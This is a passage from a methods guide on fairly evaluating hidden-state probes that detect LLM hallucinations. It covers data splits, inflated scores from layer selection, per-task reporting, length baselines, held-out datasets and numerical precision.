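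### Keep separate data for the final test

A fair test needs the labelled data split into three parts: one to fit the probe's weights, one to choose the layer, regularisation and threshold, and one to compute the final score. Answers to the same question, or based on the same document, should go into the same part. RAGTruth has six responses to every prompt, so a random split of the responses would put nearly every test prompt in the training data as well.

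The last part has to stay separate because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose 20 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and someone tests them on 200 answers, half of which are hallucinated. Each score has a standard error of about 0.034. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be 0.81 on average, even though the probes are equally good. Real configurations tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect.

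Mishra and colleagues measured how much picking the best layer for each test set inflates a probe's score. They retrained their probes on shuffled labels, which leaves nothing to learn, and tested every second layer. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. When they picked the best layer for each test set, the average rose to about 0.56, and the highest score was 0.62. They chose layers for their main results in the same way, so those scores are probably somewhat too high. With other rules for choosing the layer, the average drop in score from a change of style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160.

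The effect was much smaller on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. Rathmayr and colleagues' split-half estimate, described earlier, put the inflation at 0.002 for AUROC and 0.007 for F1.

F1 is more sensitive than AUROC to small changes in settings because they can move scores across a fixed threshold. In one experiment that averaged the probe's scores with LettuceDetect's, increasing the probe's weight from 50% to 55% left AUROC at 0.924 but raised F1 from 0.804 to 0.820. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed their probes' settings before opening the test data for RAGTruth and HaluBench, so the test results could not influence those settings.

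### Report each task separately

A probe's combined score over several tasks can hide a low score on one of them. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 over the whole RAGTruth test set, but its scores on the three tasks averaged 0.859, and its score on summaries was 0.838. The combined score is higher because of the task-type shortcut described earlier. Someone who only needs to check summaries should expect 0.838.

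The result also depends on how researchers turn token scores into a score for an answer and on where the labels come from. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate detectors, recommends reporting both, along with the calibration method.

### Compare the probe with simpler methods

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with a plain linear probe and with rules based on obvious features of the dataset. Response length is one such feature, and it is easy to test. On RAGTruth, length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 overall and 0.712 on question answering, but was close to chance on the other two tasks. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the probe's success.

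Length may matter more in Mishra and colleagues' data. When Claude rewrote the exam answers, it tended to make correct ones longer than wrong ones, and word count alone scored 0.60 to 0.77, depending on the style. The probes averaged 0.775 on the textbook style. On the original answers, where word count scored only 0.52, new probes averaged 0.653. Mishra and colleagues rightly conclude that the probes detect more than length, but length or another effect of the rewriting may have contributed to the higher scores.

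Changing the test data can remove the advantage of a simple cue such as elapsed time. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. When all the negative examples came from before the relevant moment, elapsed time alone scored 0.950. Adding negative examples from after that moment lowered that score to 0.527, while the probes still scored 0.733 to 0.905 across seven models.

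The comparison should also include asking the model whether an answer is correct. Mishra and colleagues did this by measuring the probability that each model assigned to "Yes". For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, this method was about as accurate as the probe and needed no training. A probe is more likely to be worth the effort on long answers, where models judge their own text poorly.

### Hold out a whole dataset

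Testing a probe only on new questions from its training dataset can hide a serious failure on similar questions from other datasets. When Mishra and colleagues trained probes on some medical specialties and tested them on others, AUROC fell by only 0.03. When they tested the probes on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, AUROC fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60. On the medical questions in MMLU, it fell by 0.12.

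Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of the training data didn't help (0.559 against 0.561 for the original questions). Mishra and colleagues suspect that wrong answers in MedMCQA are harder to distinguish from right ones, but they didn't test this. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend holding out a dataset even for detectors without trained weights, because those detectors' settings can also be tuned to one dataset.

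The test should include text from real users. Mishra and colleagues applied their probes to 84 questions that patients had posted online. The probe for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.739 on Claude's imitation of patients but only 0.542 on the real questions. The probes for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B did better on the real questions, scoring 0.695 and 0.680. The test answers were still artificial, because Claude extracted the correct claims from doctors' replies and wrote the incorrect versions itself.

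A small set of negated sentences is also worth adding. Mishra and colleagues' probe gave a score of 0.000, the lowest possible, to a correct statement that a drug was "not likely to be the causative agent".

### Use the same numerical precision

Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each value. Lower precision saves memory but changes the hidden states slightly. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted their probes on 16-bit hidden states, and the accidental mismatch mentioned earlier lowered their AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. A loss of 0.16 would cancel most of the gains from tuning.

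Probes can work on models compressed to lower precision. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports high scores on such models, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's best probes worked well with 4-bit models. But 4-bit precision produced invalid values at four layers of Qwen3 32B on one dataset, so they had to repeat that run with 8 bits.

Mishra and colleagues warn that running the models on a different generation of GPU can change an AUROC by about 0.02, although Rathmayr and colleagues found no difference when they repeated their extraction on another machine. The new text must also use the same template as the training text, including the space before the response. A simple check is to save the scores of a few dozen examples when fitting the probe, run the same examples through the finished system, and confirm that the scores match.
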